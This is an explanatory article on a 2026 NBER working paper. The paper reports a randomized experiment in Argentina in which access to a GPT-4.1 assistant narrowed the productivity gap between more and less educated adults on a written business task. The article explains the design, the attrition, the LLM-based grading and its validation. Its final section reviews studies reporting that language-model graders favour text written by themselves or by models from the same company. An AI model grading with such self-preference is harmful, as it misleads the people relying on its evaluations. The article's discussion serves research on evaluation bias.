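# Does generative AI narrow productivity gaps between more and less educated workers? A randomized experiment in Argentina

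## The question and the study in brief

In late 2025 a team of economists gave 1,174 adults in Argentina the same office task. Each had to read an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, study a short report, and reply with a diagnosis and a proposed solution. About half of them could use an AI assistant, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Among those without it, the more educated participants scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). Among those with it, the difference was 0.139 standard deviations. Average scores were higher with the assistant in both education groups, and the gap between the groups was about three quarters smaller.

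Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) reported these results in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* Guillermo Cruces and Diego Fernández Meijide work at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina, and Cruces also works at the University of Nottingham. Ramiro H. Gálvez and María Lombardi are at the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, and Sebastian Galiani is at the University of Maryland. They ran the experiment online between September and November 2025, with support from the Inter-American Development Bank's research network and from Sur Futuro, part of an initiative of Canada's International Development Research Centre.

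The paper appeared as Working Paper 34851 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization. NBER circulates working papers so that other economists can discuss them and suggest revisions, without the review that its official publications receive. It distributes more than 1,200 a year, all before peer review, according to its *Working Papers* page.

In the paper, the lower-education group consists of people with a high-school diploma who have completed less than half of a postsecondary degree or have no postsecondary study. The higher-education group consists of people who have completed more than half of such a degree, whether or not they have graduated. "Productivity" means the grade on one written answer, and the experiment did not measure weekly output or pay.

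### Technology and educated workers

Educated workers have often gained the most from new technology. Cruces and colleagues rely for this history on Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz's book *The Race Between Education and Technology* (2008) and a 2011 handbook chapter by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Economists call a technology skill-biased when it raises the output of skilled workers more than that of other workers. A spreadsheet program, for example, helps someone who already knows how to build a budget more than someone who doesn't. Employers then compete harder for skilled workers, and the wage gap widens unless schools and universities produce enough new graduates to meet the demand, which is the race in Goldin and Katz's title.

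The argument rests on the idea of human capital, the skills and knowledge a person has built up through education and experience. People spend years and money acquiring it, and they expect better work and better pay in return. If software can supply some of what a degree used to, that return may shrink. *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), from the US Congressional Research Service, lists the devaluation of skills that people gained "via costly investments in education" among the worries that AI has raised, alongside lost jobs.

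Generative AI reopened the question because it can do a good deal of cognitive work itself, such as reading a report, organizing an argument and drafting an email. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor suggested that it might therefore be "skill-democratizing", letting people with limited formal training take on tasks that used to require a long education. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu expected the effects to be more modest and less equally shared. His model separates "easy-to-learn" tasks, where someone can check objectively whether the result is right, from "hard-to-learn" tasks that call for judgment in context, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) explains. The Argentine exercise is probably closer to the easy end, because participants had all the information they needed and the problem had a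 root cause that a grader could mark as found or missed.

Lombardi, a member of the Argentine team, told newspaper readers in *Will AI Democratize Skills?* that the key question is how the gains from higher productivity will be distributed. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, lists the team's result among the evidence behind a popular story in which AI is "the great equalizer", but thinks that story needs caution. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, also cites the three-quarters figure, then argues that AI could narrow wage gaps between workers and still leave society more unequal. Not all experiments show weaker performers catching up. In November 2026, Roldán-Monés (2026), in *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, described a literature with findings in both directions and still treated the question of who benefits as open.

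### Why the team went outside firms

Economists had already run many experiments on AI at work, mostly within a single firm or occupation. That setting works well for testing whether weaker performers catch up with stronger ones in the same job, and they usually do, but it is poorly suited to studying differences in education.

Workers in the same job differ much less in schooling than the population does, because hiring and task assignment "compress educational heterogeneity", in the words of Cruces and colleagues. Suppose a company hires fifty people to answer customers' questions, all at the same wage. Most people with advanced degrees apply elsewhere, and most applicants who struggle with written instructions fail the interview. Those hired despite having little schooling presumably have other strengths. A researcher who compares the more and less educated employees will therefore find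 only a small productivity gap, if any, and will learn little about people the company never hired. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang's 2023 experiment with ChatGPT had an even narrower range of education: all 444 participants were college-educated professionals.

Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited people aged 25 to 45 from survey panels, whatever their job, and gave them all the same kind of problem. More educated people also had to do better on the task without AI, or there would be no gap for the assistant to close. Matthias Haslberger and colleagues had found no such gap in Britain when they tested a representative sample of working-age adults. The Argentine team piloted its task until people in the lower-education group found it challenging but could still complete it without AI. To the authors' knowledge, this is the first study to compare education groups directly on the same AI-assisted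 task.

The experiment sacrificed realism. Participants had no colleagues to ask and no job to keep, and the exercise took 21 minutes on average. The authors describe this as a deliberate trade-off. It seems reasonable for learning what people can produce with an AI assistant, but it is a bad one for learning how an employer would then reassign work or set wages, which the authors do not claim to have studied.

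### How to read the numbers

The experiment's software randomly assigned participants to a treatment group, which got the assistant, or a control group, which did not. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from people who don't. They may be keener, for example, or better with computers. Random assignment doesn't depend on these traits, so with enough participants the two groups will be alike on average before the task begins. If their scores then differ by more than chance would explain, access to the assistant is the cause. The effect of access can be smaller than the effect of use, because members of the treatment group were free to ignore the assistant.

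The experiment did not assign education at random. The gap of 0.548 in the control group may reflect what people learned in their courses, but it may also reflect family background, work experience, or whatever led some of them to stay in education longer, and the experiment cannot separate these. It does support a causal claim about the change in the gap, because it randomly assigned access to the assistant within each education group.

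Scores are reported in **standard deviations (SD)** because a raw grade from 0 to 10 is hard to interpret without knowing how much grades usually vary. The researchers set the average of the lower-education control group to zero and used the standard deviation of that group's scores as the unit, so a score of 1 is one SD above that average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.548 SD would put the average member of the higher-education control group ahead of about 71 percent of the lower-education control group. The real scores did not follow a bell curve closely, so the percentage is only a rough guide, but it does show that the two groups overlapped a great deal even without AI.

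A different sample of 1,174 Argentines would have produced a slightly different gap. The standard error estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample, and it is 0.086 for the gap of 0.548. The **95 percent confidence interval** extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap, from roughly 0.38 to 0.72. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value.

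**Statistical significance.** The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one found, if the true difference were zero. Economists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 10, 5 or 1 percent, and they report which threshold it meets. The control group's education gap is significant at the 1 percent level. The gap that remained with the assistant, 0.139 SD, has a p-value of 0.110, so it isn't significant at any of these levels. This doesn't show that the gap vanished, because the confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.31 SD. The data are therefore consistent with no remaining gap, but also with one more than half the size of the control group's.

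**Preregistration.** Researchers who can choose among many outcomes and many ways to divide a sample can usually find a significant result somewhere. To guard against this, they can preregister a study, which means publicly recording what they will measure and how before they analyse the data. Cruces and colleagues registered their experiment on 28 August 2025 under the title *Does large language model technology really equalize low- and high-skill workers?* (2025), and the registry made the entry public on 3 September. They fixed in advance the line between the two education groups, the main outcomes and the weights within the score. Fixing the education line mattered most, because Argentina has many people with unfinished degrees, and moving them between groups afterwards could have changed the result. Some later parts of the paper lack this protection, including an analysis of how much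 effort people put in alongside the assistant, which Cruces and colleagues describe as exploratory.

**Skill and performance.** In a 2011 chapter, Acemoglu and Autor define skills as "a worker's endowment of capabilities for performing various tasks". *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, uses the same definition for an experiment with consultants. By this definition, a person can perform a task better without becoming more skilled, because a tool has done part of the work. Cruces and colleagues think the assistant in their experiment narrowed differences in what people could produce on the task but left differences in human capital unchanged.

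### The versions of the paper

The NBER working paper is dated 16 February 2026. A version from the Universidad Torcuato Di Tella's School of Government followed in March, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, issued the paper that year as Discussion Paper 21299. The authors then revised the text. The revision, dated May 2026, appeared on the preprint server arXiv in August. NBER's catalogue entry now shows the newer abstract as well.

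The main estimates are identical to the third decimal place in the March and May versions, but some of the framing is more careful in May. In March, Cruces and colleagues wrote that generative AI could perform complex cognitive tasks "unlike previous technologies". In May, they changed this to "more directly than many previous technologies".

The larger change concerns delegation, which means letting the assistant produce the answer with little thought from the user. Right after the task, every participant answered a few questions about it without AI. The March text already reported the results of this follow-up, including a modest gain for lower-education participants who had used the assistant during the task. The May text adds a second research question based on the follow-up, which is whether people used the assistant productively or merely handed the work over, so that the benefit would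 fade once the assistant was gone. It gives the follow-up its own section and compares participants by how much help they requested and how long they spent on the task.

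## The participants, the task and the assistant

### From 74,449 invitations to 1,174 answers

Three survey companies, Wonder, Opinaia and Offerwise, emailed invitations to 74,449 members of their panels, people who had signed up to answer questionnaires for small payments. Cruces and colleagues had asked the companies for people aged 25 to 45 who had at least finished high school. The study excluded adults who left school earlier, so its lower-education group does not represent the least educated people in Argentina. The emails mentioned the panel's usual payment and said that the exercise would take about 20 minutes and required a computer.

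The experiment's website recorded 3,662 entries. The researchers kept only the first from each internet address, which left 3,002, or about 4 percent of the number invited. Of these, 2,445 used a computer, 1,858 agreed to take part, and 1,802 filled in a short questionnaire about themselves. The software randomly assigned the 1,795 who met the age and education criteria, 922 to the control group and 873 to the treatment group.

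Of those, 1,188 finished. The team discarded 14 submissions: one copied answer, three from a few days in late October when a hosting fault cut off the assistant, and ten that were gibberish. That left 1,174 people, 520 in the lower-education group and 654 in the higher.

This was nearly twice the planned number. In a pilot, the gap between the education groups without AI was around 0.7 SD, and the gains from the assistant were about 0.8 SD for the less educated and 0.3 SD for the more educated. The team calculated in the registry entry, *Does large language model technology really equalize low- and high-skill workers?*, that 600 participants would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting effects of that size. They planned to recruit more if it went smoothly, and named the need for a computer as one of the main obstacles.

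The computer rule excluded 557 people who had opened the site on another device. It must have put off many more, since the invitation mentioned it. At the end of 2022, 62.6 percent of urban households in Argentina had a computer, while 89.3 percent of people aged four and over used a mobile phone, according to official figures reported by Noticias del 6, an Argentine news site. Some people without a computer at home can use one at work, but that is easier for an office clerk than for a bricklayer. Cruces and colleagues found that the rule was "slightly more limiting" for less educated people, which is why this group makes up 44 percent of the sample rather than half.

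The lower-education participants were therefore probably more comfortable using a keyboard than other Argentines with the same schooling. This could have made the gap without AI smaller than it would be in the whole population. It could also have made the assistant easier for them to use. We can't tell from the experiment which effect matters more.

Another 621 people, or 35 percent of those assigned to a group, dropped out later or had their submissions discarded. These losses are potentially more damaging than earlier ones because they could make the two groups no longer comparable, for example if people who struggled gave up in the treatment group but carried on in the control group. There is little sign of this in the completion rates, which were 64 percent in the treatment group and 66 percent in the control group (p = 0.373). Among lower-education participants, the two rates were almost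 identical. Among higher-education participants, those with the assistant were 3.7 percentage points less likely to finish, which could easily be chance (p = 0.221).

About two thirds of the lower-education group finished, and a slightly smaller share of the higher-education group did. Lower-education participants who dropped out were about a year older than those who stayed, and 56 percent of them were women, compared with 49 percent of those who stayed. In the higher-education group, those who dropped out looked similar to those who stayed.

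But the researchers could compare them only on age, gender, schooling and work. They had no measure of patience or dislike of writing, which seem likely to affect whether someone abandons a task like this one. The economist Stefanie Stantcheva, whose guide to online survey experiments the team cites, puts the usual dropout rate between 15 percent and somewhat above 30 percent. The Argentine rate is near the top of that range, although most of the experiments she reviewed were much less demanding. The results describe adults who are willing to finish a written exercise, which is also how some employers would describe the people they hire.

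### Half a degree as the dividing line

Comparing education groups requires deciding where to put people who started a degree but didn't finish it. Argentina has many of them, partly because starting is easy. Under Law 27.204, published on Argentina.gob.ar, everyone who completes secondary school may enter a degree course without restriction, and state institutions may not charge for it. Many students stop after completing a small part of the course.

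Cruces and colleagues divide people who started university but didn't finish between the lower- and higher-education groups, according to how far they got. Economists who study technology and inequality often put them in a middle category called "some college". Here, a law student who left after passing four courses is grouped with people who never enrolled, while one who left a year before the end is grouped with graduates. Graduates of technical and professional institutes outside the universities also count as higher-education, because their courses usually last three years or more.

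In the lower-education group, 64 percent had only a high-school diploma and 36 percent had completed less than half of a postsecondary degree. In the higher-education group, 29 percent had passed the halfway point without finishing, 63 percent had finished, and 8 percent also had a graduate degree. A person just below the halfway point may differ very little from a person just above it. The two groups therefore differ less than if one had only people who stopped at high school and the other only people with degrees, which probably makes the productivity gap without AI smaller.

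The authors report that they preregistered this dividing line. In the public part of the registry entry, they define skill by "educational attainment" but give no cut-off, and a reader has to request access to see the rest.

The two groups were similar in age, averaging about 35, and each had roughly equal numbers of men and women. In the higher-education group, 89 percent had a job, compared with 78 percent in the lower-education group. The higher-education group also reported more work experience (11.6 years on average, compared with 10.3) and was somewhat more likely to have used AI before (77 percent, compared with 68 percent). Any of these differences could contribute to the education gap.

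### The burger problem

The software gave each participant one of three versions of the task at random. In one of them, the participant helps to manage a premium burger delivery business with two branches, North and South. The boss, Ramiro, writes that the North branch has been getting low ratings in recent weeks because deliveries take too long. Ramiro attaches a report and asks three questions:

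- Does the problem come from the delivery platform?
- Does the North branch have more orders than the South branch, or have its orders grown faster?
- Does anything else in the report help to explain what is happening?

Ramiro also asks the participant to suggest a solution to the problem, and to back up the answers because other members of the team will see them.

The report begins with a graph of daily orders at each branch over three weeks. It then lists the average times for each stage of an order during the last two weeks.

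| Stage | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the order | 10 min | 9 min | 1 min |
| Preparing the food | 29 min | 18 min | 11 min |
| Delivering it to the customer | 15 min | 13 min | 2 min |
| Total | 54 min | 40 min | 14 min |

The participants saw the times for each stage but had to work out the totals and differences themselves. An order from the North branch takes 14 minutes longer on average, and preparation accounts for 11 of them. This largely answers Ramiro's first question, since most of the delay arises in the kitchen, although the couriers are also a little slower in the North.

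The next step is to find out why the kitchen is slow. The bottom row of the employee table, the last item in the report, could mislead a hasty reader. It shows 12 employees at each branch, who have worked there for an average of 11.6 months in the North and 6.0 months in the South. The reader could conclude that the North has the more experienced team and look elsewhere for the cause.

But the North's average includes six cleaners with 15 months each and four burger assemblers with 12 months each. Its two grill workers average half a month, while the South's two average four months. Half a month also fits the timing of the complaints, since the ratings fell only in recent weeks.

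A good reply would therefore attribute the delay to inexperienced grill staff and propose something specific, such as having one of the South's cooks train them for a week or two. The participant has to infer the cause from the report by connecting a slow stage in one list with a short tenure in another, while disregarding a misleading average.

In the cafeteria version, a company has two sites with 125 employees each, but the North site buys fewer lunches than the South site. This is because 81 employees in the North are administrative staff who can work from home on Fridays, compared with 20 in the South. In the appliance version, an online shop's portable heaters and fans failed to sell in their usual seasons in 2024, apparently because the shop's promotional emails had advertised heaters in the Argentine summer and fans as winter approached.

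None of the three versions requires knowledge of the business. They favour people who are used to reading tables and writing to a manager, but the team wanted to test that kind of skill. Only 25 percent of the lower-education control group said the exercise bore no resemblance to anything they had done at work or elsewhere.

### What the assistant knew

The treatment group saw the same email and report, with a chat window below them. The researchers had loaded the report into the assistant, including the graph and tables, but not the boss's email. To get answers to Ramiro's three questions, participants had to paste or rephrase them in the chat, and a note on the page reminded them that the assistant had access only to the report.

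The team gave the assistant hidden instructions to help users interpret the report and answer all their questions. But if a message made no sense, such as one containing only a full stop or "bla bla", the assistant was to withhold the full solution and reply with something like "How can I help you?" The team built the chat window themselves because Qualtrics, their survey software, could not give them enough control over the assistant or record every exchange.

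The assistant already had the report loaded, so participants only had to explain what the boss wanted and judge the responses. In an office, they would first have to find the right documents and add them to the chat, and might leave out an important table. The experiment was therefore a favourable setting for inexperienced users, although an AI assistant with access to a company's files would offer a similar advantage.

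Before the task, the treatment group also completed a short tutorial. It showed a map of South America and asked for a short paragraph naming the largest country and the countries around it. The assistant had access to the map but not the question. Participants first typed "Solve the task" and got a description of the map, which did not answer the question. They then typed the question, and finally asked for the answer as a paragraph. The tutorial taught them that they had to give the assistant the request, as they would with the boss's email on the next page. In the treatment group, 94 percent tried the assistant during the tutorial and 77 percent finished the tutorial, with almost no difference between the education groups.

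The tutorial suggested that participants could ask the assistant to edit their own draft, answer specific questions, or solve the whole task from the instructions. They could paste in part or all of what it wrote, and the researchers promised not to treat this as "copying". Using the assistant was optional, and the prize would depend only on the answer.

The control group had no tutorial before the task, so the experiment tests the combined effect of an assistant and a few minutes of training in how to use it. In the March version of the paper, Cruces and colleagues wrote that the practice exercise did not give the treatment group "any specific advantage". In May they dropped that phrase and wrote that the tutorial was meant to familiarize people with the need to provide instructions or context. The later description is more accurate because the exercise taught a skill that the task required,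 even though it revealed nothing about burgers or cafeterias. It may have helped most those who had never used AI, and the lower-education group had more of them. The productivity gap might therefore narrow less at a company that gave its staff a chatbot without any training.

After the experiment, the researchers offered the control group a look at the tutorial and the assistant. Overall, 62 percent were interested, and the share was about the same in both education groups.

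### The prize

On top of the panel's usual payment, participants could win up to 25,000 Argentine pesos (about US$18) in supermarket gift cards. The top prize was worth more than 15 hours of work at the minimum wage, which was then 1,610 pesos an hour. The researchers asked participants to take the task seriously, as if it were their job, and said they would evaluate the answers as a boss would. The prize would range from nothing for very poor work to the full amount for very good work. It also depended on a few follow-up questions.

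The researchers awarded prizes by ranking each participant only against others with the same education level and the same access to the assistant. The top third of each of these four groups received AR$25,000, the middle third AR$12,500 and the bottom third nothing. They chose this rule for simplicity and fairness, since a single ranking would have given most of the money to people who happened to get the assistant. The instructions did not mention the ranking, so it is unlikely to have affected how hard anyone tried.

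### Who used AI

In the treatment group, 84 percent of participants used the assistant during the task (81 percent of those with lower education and 86 percent of those with higher education). The rest did not use it, despite the tutorial and the prize, but their scores still count towards the treatment group's average.

A more awkward problem is that people in the control group could open ChatGPT in another tab. The researchers told everyone twice not to consult outside sources or ask for help. The software recorded each time someone left the page and displayed a reminder that this was against the rules. During the task, 31 percent of the control group left the page at least once, compared with 19 percent of the treatment group, perhaps because some people in the control group were looking for the help that the treatment group already had.

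Someone who left the page may have been using AI or just checking their email. The software therefore also saved a copy of each unfinished answer every minute, a method the team took from Noy and Zhang's experiment with ChatGPT. For people in the control group who had left the page, the researchers searched these copies and the final answers for direct traces of a chatbot, such as emojis, bullet points or stray pieces of a conversation with one. They found such traces for 6 percent of the control group.

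They then looked for sudden growth in the text. Typing adds a few words at a time, so a large block appearing between one snapshot and the next suggests pasting. The median largest jump was 198 words among treated participants who used the assistant and 28 among those who didn't. The team set a threshold of 75 words and counted anyone in the control group who had left the page and made a larger jump as a suspected AI user. This added another 7 percent, for a total of 13 percent (11 percent of the lower-education control group and 15 percent of the higher-education one). Most of the people who had left the page showed only small jumps, much like those who had stayed.

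The true figure could be higher. A quarter of the treated participants who used the assistant never made a jump of more than 75 words, so the threshold would miss control participants who worked in the same way unless they left some direct trace. Cruces and colleagues point out that if someone pasted in a chatbot's answer and then reworded it, a snapshot would probably have caught the original. But someone could also have read an answer off a phone and typed it in without leaving the page. The figure may also wrongly include a few people, such as those who drafted their own reply in a word processor and pasted it in.

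If outside help worked at all, it raised the control group's scores, so the measured effect of access is probably somewhat too small in both education groups. The effect on the education gap is harder to determine, because it depends on how much the help raised each group's scores. Access to the assistant increased the share of people using AI by 70 percentage points in the lower-education group and 71 in the higher-education group, so a difference in uptake can't explain why one group gained more than the other.

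### An imbalance in schooling

By chance, random assignment left the groups uneven on education, the characteristic that matters most to the study. Before anyone dropped out, 31.1 percent of the control group had only a high-school diploma, against 24.9 percent of the treatment group (p = 0.003). Part of that imbalance remained in the final sample, where 67.8 percent of lower-education participants in the control group had only high school, compared with 59.8 percent in the treatment group (p = 0.061).

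The lower-education participants who got the assistant therefore had slightly more schooling than those who didn't. If a year or two at university helps someone write a business email, part of the assistant's apparent effect could come from that schooling, and the gap would seem to close more than it did.

The possible error is small, though. Suppose people who had started a degree would outscore people who never had by 0.548 SD, the whole gap between the two education groups in the control condition. This probably overstates the difference, since all of these people had completed less than half of a degree. An excess of eight percentage points would then raise the treated group's average by about 0.04 SD, compared with the fall of about 0.41 SD in the education gap.

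Cruces and colleagues describe the groups as balanced based on joint tests, which check whether the differences between two groups, taken together, are larger than chance would produce. The p-value is 0.172 for everyone the software assigned, 0.616 for those who finished, and 0.436 for finishers in the lower-education group. Researchers who compare a dozen characteristics should expect one or two to look uneven, and a joint test allows for this. But it can also miss an imbalance in a single important characteristic, and a p-value of 0.003 is unusual even among a dozen comparisons.

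Their other checks address the problem more directly. They estimated the effects again while adjusting for educational attainment, age, gender, employment, work experience and task version, and the results remained close to the main ones. They also redefined the education groups, first by leaving out everyone with an unfinished degree, then by counting anyone with any postsecondary study as higher-education. Under both definitions, everyone in the lower-education group has only a high-school diploma, so its treated and control members no longer differ in schooling level. Lower-education participants still gained more from the assistant, by a similar margin.

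## How the answers were scored

### The scale

Cruces and colleagues preregistered a scale with two parts. Each reply gets a grade from 0 to 10 for content and another from 0 to 10 for writing, and content counts for two thirds of the task score:

task score = (2 × content + writing) / 3

Good answers to the boss's three questions earn 2 content points each. The other 4 points are for the proposed solution: 1 for addressing the root cause, up to 2 for being concrete, and 1 for being realistic. A solution that misses the root cause gets none of these 4 points, however practical it is.

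Some replies propose several actions, so the researchers score each action separately and keep the best. Let r be 1 if an action addresses the root cause and 0 if it doesn't, let c be its mark for concreteness (0 to 2), and let p be its mark for realism (0 or 1). Then:

solution score = the largest value of r × (1 + c + p) among the proposed actions

The writing grade consists of 2 points for spelling and grammar, 3 for clarity, 4 for organization and 1 for tone. A reply shorter than 200 characters that scores 0 for content also scores 0 for writing, because a reply of a few words can be clear and correctly spelled but useless to the boss.

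Suppose a participant sent this invented reply to the burger task:

> Hi Ramiro, I looked at the report. The platform isnt the main problem, delivery takes 15 minutes in the North and 13 in the South but the kitchen takes 29 and in the South its 18. I think its because the two people on the grill only started two weeks ago. They need training. Also we could give 20% off the next order to anyone who waits more than 50 minutes. Regards, Ana

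A grader might mark it as follows:

| Item | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the platform to blame? | 2 of 2 | Correct, with times from both branches |
| Are orders higher or growing faster? | 0 of 2 | No answer |
| Anything else relevant? | 2 of 2 | Identifies the new grill staff |
| Solution | 3 of 4 | Addresses the cause, but vaguely |
| Spelling and grammar | 1 of 2 | Missing apostrophes |
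| Clarity | 2 of 3 | One sentence crams in four figures |
| Organization | 2 of 4 | A single block of text |
| Tone | 1 of 1 | Suitable for a boss |

Training the grill staff addresses the root cause and is realistic, but Ana doesn't suggest who should train them or when. It gets 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 3. The discount is more concrete, but it wouldn't speed up the kitchen, so it gets 0 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0. Ana's solution score is the higher of the two, 3. Her content grade is 7, her writing grade is 6, and her task score is (14 + 6) / 3, or about 6.7. If Ana had offered only the discount, her content grade would have been 4 and her task score about 4.7.

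### Grading by GPT-5-mini

Another grader could reasonably give Ana 3 points for clarity, or only 1 for organization. The researchers used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to apply the scale consistently to 1,174 replies. During the pilot, they had written a rubric for each version of the task, with the boss's email, the report, the criteria for each item, and short examples of answers for each possible mark.

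GPT-5-mini received one reply at a time, along with the rubric, but no information about the participant's education or access to the assistant. It was told to grade very strictly, infer nothing that the participant had not written, and give 0 points for anything missing. It returned a mark for every item and every proposed action. Ordinary code then chose the best action, applied the 200-character rule and calculated the totals. This prevented GPT-5-mini from making errors in the penalty or the arithmetic, though it could still misjudge whether an action addressed the root cause.

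A language model can grade the same reply differently on different occasions, so the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times and averaged the results. For 83 percent of replies, the highest and lowest of the ten grades were less than 1.5 points apart. Correlations between pairs of runs ranged from 0.981 to 0.986, where 1 would mean that the grades rose and fell together perfectly. The estimated effects of access were almost identical in every run.

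These figures show that the grading is repeatable, but not that it is accurate, because a biased grader can make the same error ten times.

GPT-5-mini also graded the one open question in the follow-up on a scale from 0 to 2. The two multiple-choice questions were scored with an answer key.

### Comparing the grades with other graders' grades

The preregistration called for people to grade about a tenth of the replies. Two economics students at the Universidad de San Andrés, an undergraduate and a master's student, independently graded 117 of them with the same rubric. The researchers drew the sample at random from every combination of task version, education group and treatment group, and from both high- and low-scoring replies. The students did not know which group a reply came from, or that some participants had used an assistant. The researchers told them that quality could vary a lot,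 and asked them not to mark down a reply for seeming too good, as if AI had written it.

Cruces and colleagues also had two models from other companies, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 3.0, grade all the replies once. The estimated effects of access were somewhat larger with Claude's grades and somewhat smaller with Gemini's. With both, the estimated narrowing of the education gap stayed very close to the original.

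All of these graders worked from the team's own criteria, so the rubric could still be at fault. The team therefore hired an outside researcher, Santiago Afonso, to design new grading procedures from the registered scale and the task materials without seeing the detailed rubric. Afonso had the replies but did not know which groups they came from.

For the first method, Afonso used GPT-5.1-Pro to turn the registered scale into a new rubric, then used another version of GPT-5.1 to grade each reply with it. The second method added a fact sheet for each task version, listing the root cause and common misreadings of the report, so the grader did not have to work these out again for every reply.

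In Afonso's third method, a model ranked replies to the same task version instead of giving them points. It ranked them in groups of ten, from best to worst, with no ties. Each pair of neighbours in the ranking counted as a match won by the higher-ranked reply, so a group of ten produced nine matches. Each reply took part in about 20 matches overall.

Afonso converted these results into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Every reply starts at 1,000, and after each match the winner takes points from the loser. The number of points depends on how surprising the result is:

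points gained by the winner = 32 × (1 − the winner's expected chance of winning)

Two replies rated 1,000 each have an even chance of winning, so the winner rises to 1,016 and the loser falls to 984. Under the standard chess formula, a reply rated 1,100 has about a 76 percent chance of beating one rated 900, so a win raises its rating by only about 8 points, while a loss lowers it by about 24. After many matches, the best replies have the highest ratings. Because each reply is matched only against others from the same task version, the researchers standardized the ratings within each version before combining them.

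The table below compares all these grades with the average of GPT-5-mini's ten runs. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight line, while the rank correlation depends only on how each set orders the replies.

| Grader or method | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First student | 0.918 | 0.939 |
| Second student | 0.950 | 0.951 |
| Average of both students | 0.951 | 0.957 |
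| New rubric | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| New rubric with fact sheets | 0.928 | 0.926 |
| Elo ratings | 0.784 | 0.934 |

The Elo ratings match the original grades much more closely in the order of the replies than in the distances between them. The original scale stops at 0 and 10, but Elo ratings have no upper or lower limit, so the best and worst replies can score far from the rest.

The education gap narrowed significantly under all three of Afonso's methods. The researchers accidentally omitted 29 replies from the set they sent for this exercise, but the results held when they filled in the missing scores with the lowest, highest, mean or median score of the relevant group.

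### Does an AI grader favour AI text?

The most serious objection to the grading is that a language model may overrate text written by a language model. The main grader, GPT-5-mini, and the assistant were both OpenAI models. If GPT-5-mini overrated AI text, the average gain from the assistant would look too large. The narrowing of the gap between education groups could also look too large, because 70 percent of the lower-education participants who used the assistant submitted a reply copied entirely from it, compared with 60 percent of the higher-education participants who used it.

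Researchers have found such preferences in other settings. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, asked models to choose between products based on advertisements. GPT-4 chose the product with an advertisement written by GPT-4 over the one with a human-written advertisement almost nine times out of ten, while human research assistants preferred the GPT-4 version only 28 percent of the time. With summaries of scientific papers, the humans also leaned towards GPT-4's text, so some of the models' preference there may reflect better writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models that screen résumés. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), reports a bias of 68 to 88 percent towards the model's own résumés over human ones, even with content quality held constant.

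In both studies the models had to choose between texts, whereas GPT-5-mini marked one reply at a time against set criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a more similar task, in which models decided whether an answer met each item in a rubric. Self-preference was milder than in head-to-head comparisons, but it persisted even when a computer program could check the right verdict. On a set of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 too high, relative to a panel of models. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy, which suggests that there is more reason to doubt the writing grade in Argentina than the content grade.

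The Argentine grader, though, was marking an older model from the same company, not its own work. The evidence on whether graders favour models from their own company is mixed. In the medical test, GPT-5 was slightly harsh on another OpenAI model, while Google's Gemma models tended to favour each other. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) compared AI grades with human grades for mathematical proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini clearly favoured answers from OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also favoured them, by 8.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3-mini gave them 3.7 percent fewer points.

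Some of the reported bias may also be an artefact. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a model judging a problem it got wrong may be guessing. They replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer, and the judge often favoured that one too. On average, this uncertainty accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also reports no significant self-preference in blind grading after adjusting for quality, although the judges differed widely. By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model tested on medical questions ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding who wrote each answer made little difference. Hiding from GPT-5-mini which participants had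 the assistant therefore gives little protection against self-preference.

A high grade for AI text doesn't always reflect bias. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean literature students used a 100-point rubric to grade 6 essays by school students and 24 by AI models. The AI essays scored 18 points higher on average, and spelling and an appropriate register accounted for 45 percent of the difference. The Argentine scale also rewards these qualities, but less heavily, with spelling, grammar and tone together making up a tenth of the task score. Employers would presumably value them in a work email too.

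The regrading by Claude and Gemini makes it unlikely that a preference for OpenAI's prose explains the narrowing. It can't rule out that all of these models share a preference for AI prose. Afonso's first two methods are less helpful here because they also used OpenAI models.

Only the students' grades come from outside this circle, and their correlation of 0.951 with GPT-5-mini's grades is weaker evidence on this point than it seems. If GPT-5-mini agreed perfectly with the students except that it added half a standard deviation to the grade of every reply from the treatment group, the correlation would still be about 0.98, because those replies were already better on average. Cruces and colleagues also plotted the two sets of grades against each other, and most of the points lay close to the line where both are equal. This is more reassuring, because a large bonus for AI text should have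 moved many points away from that line.

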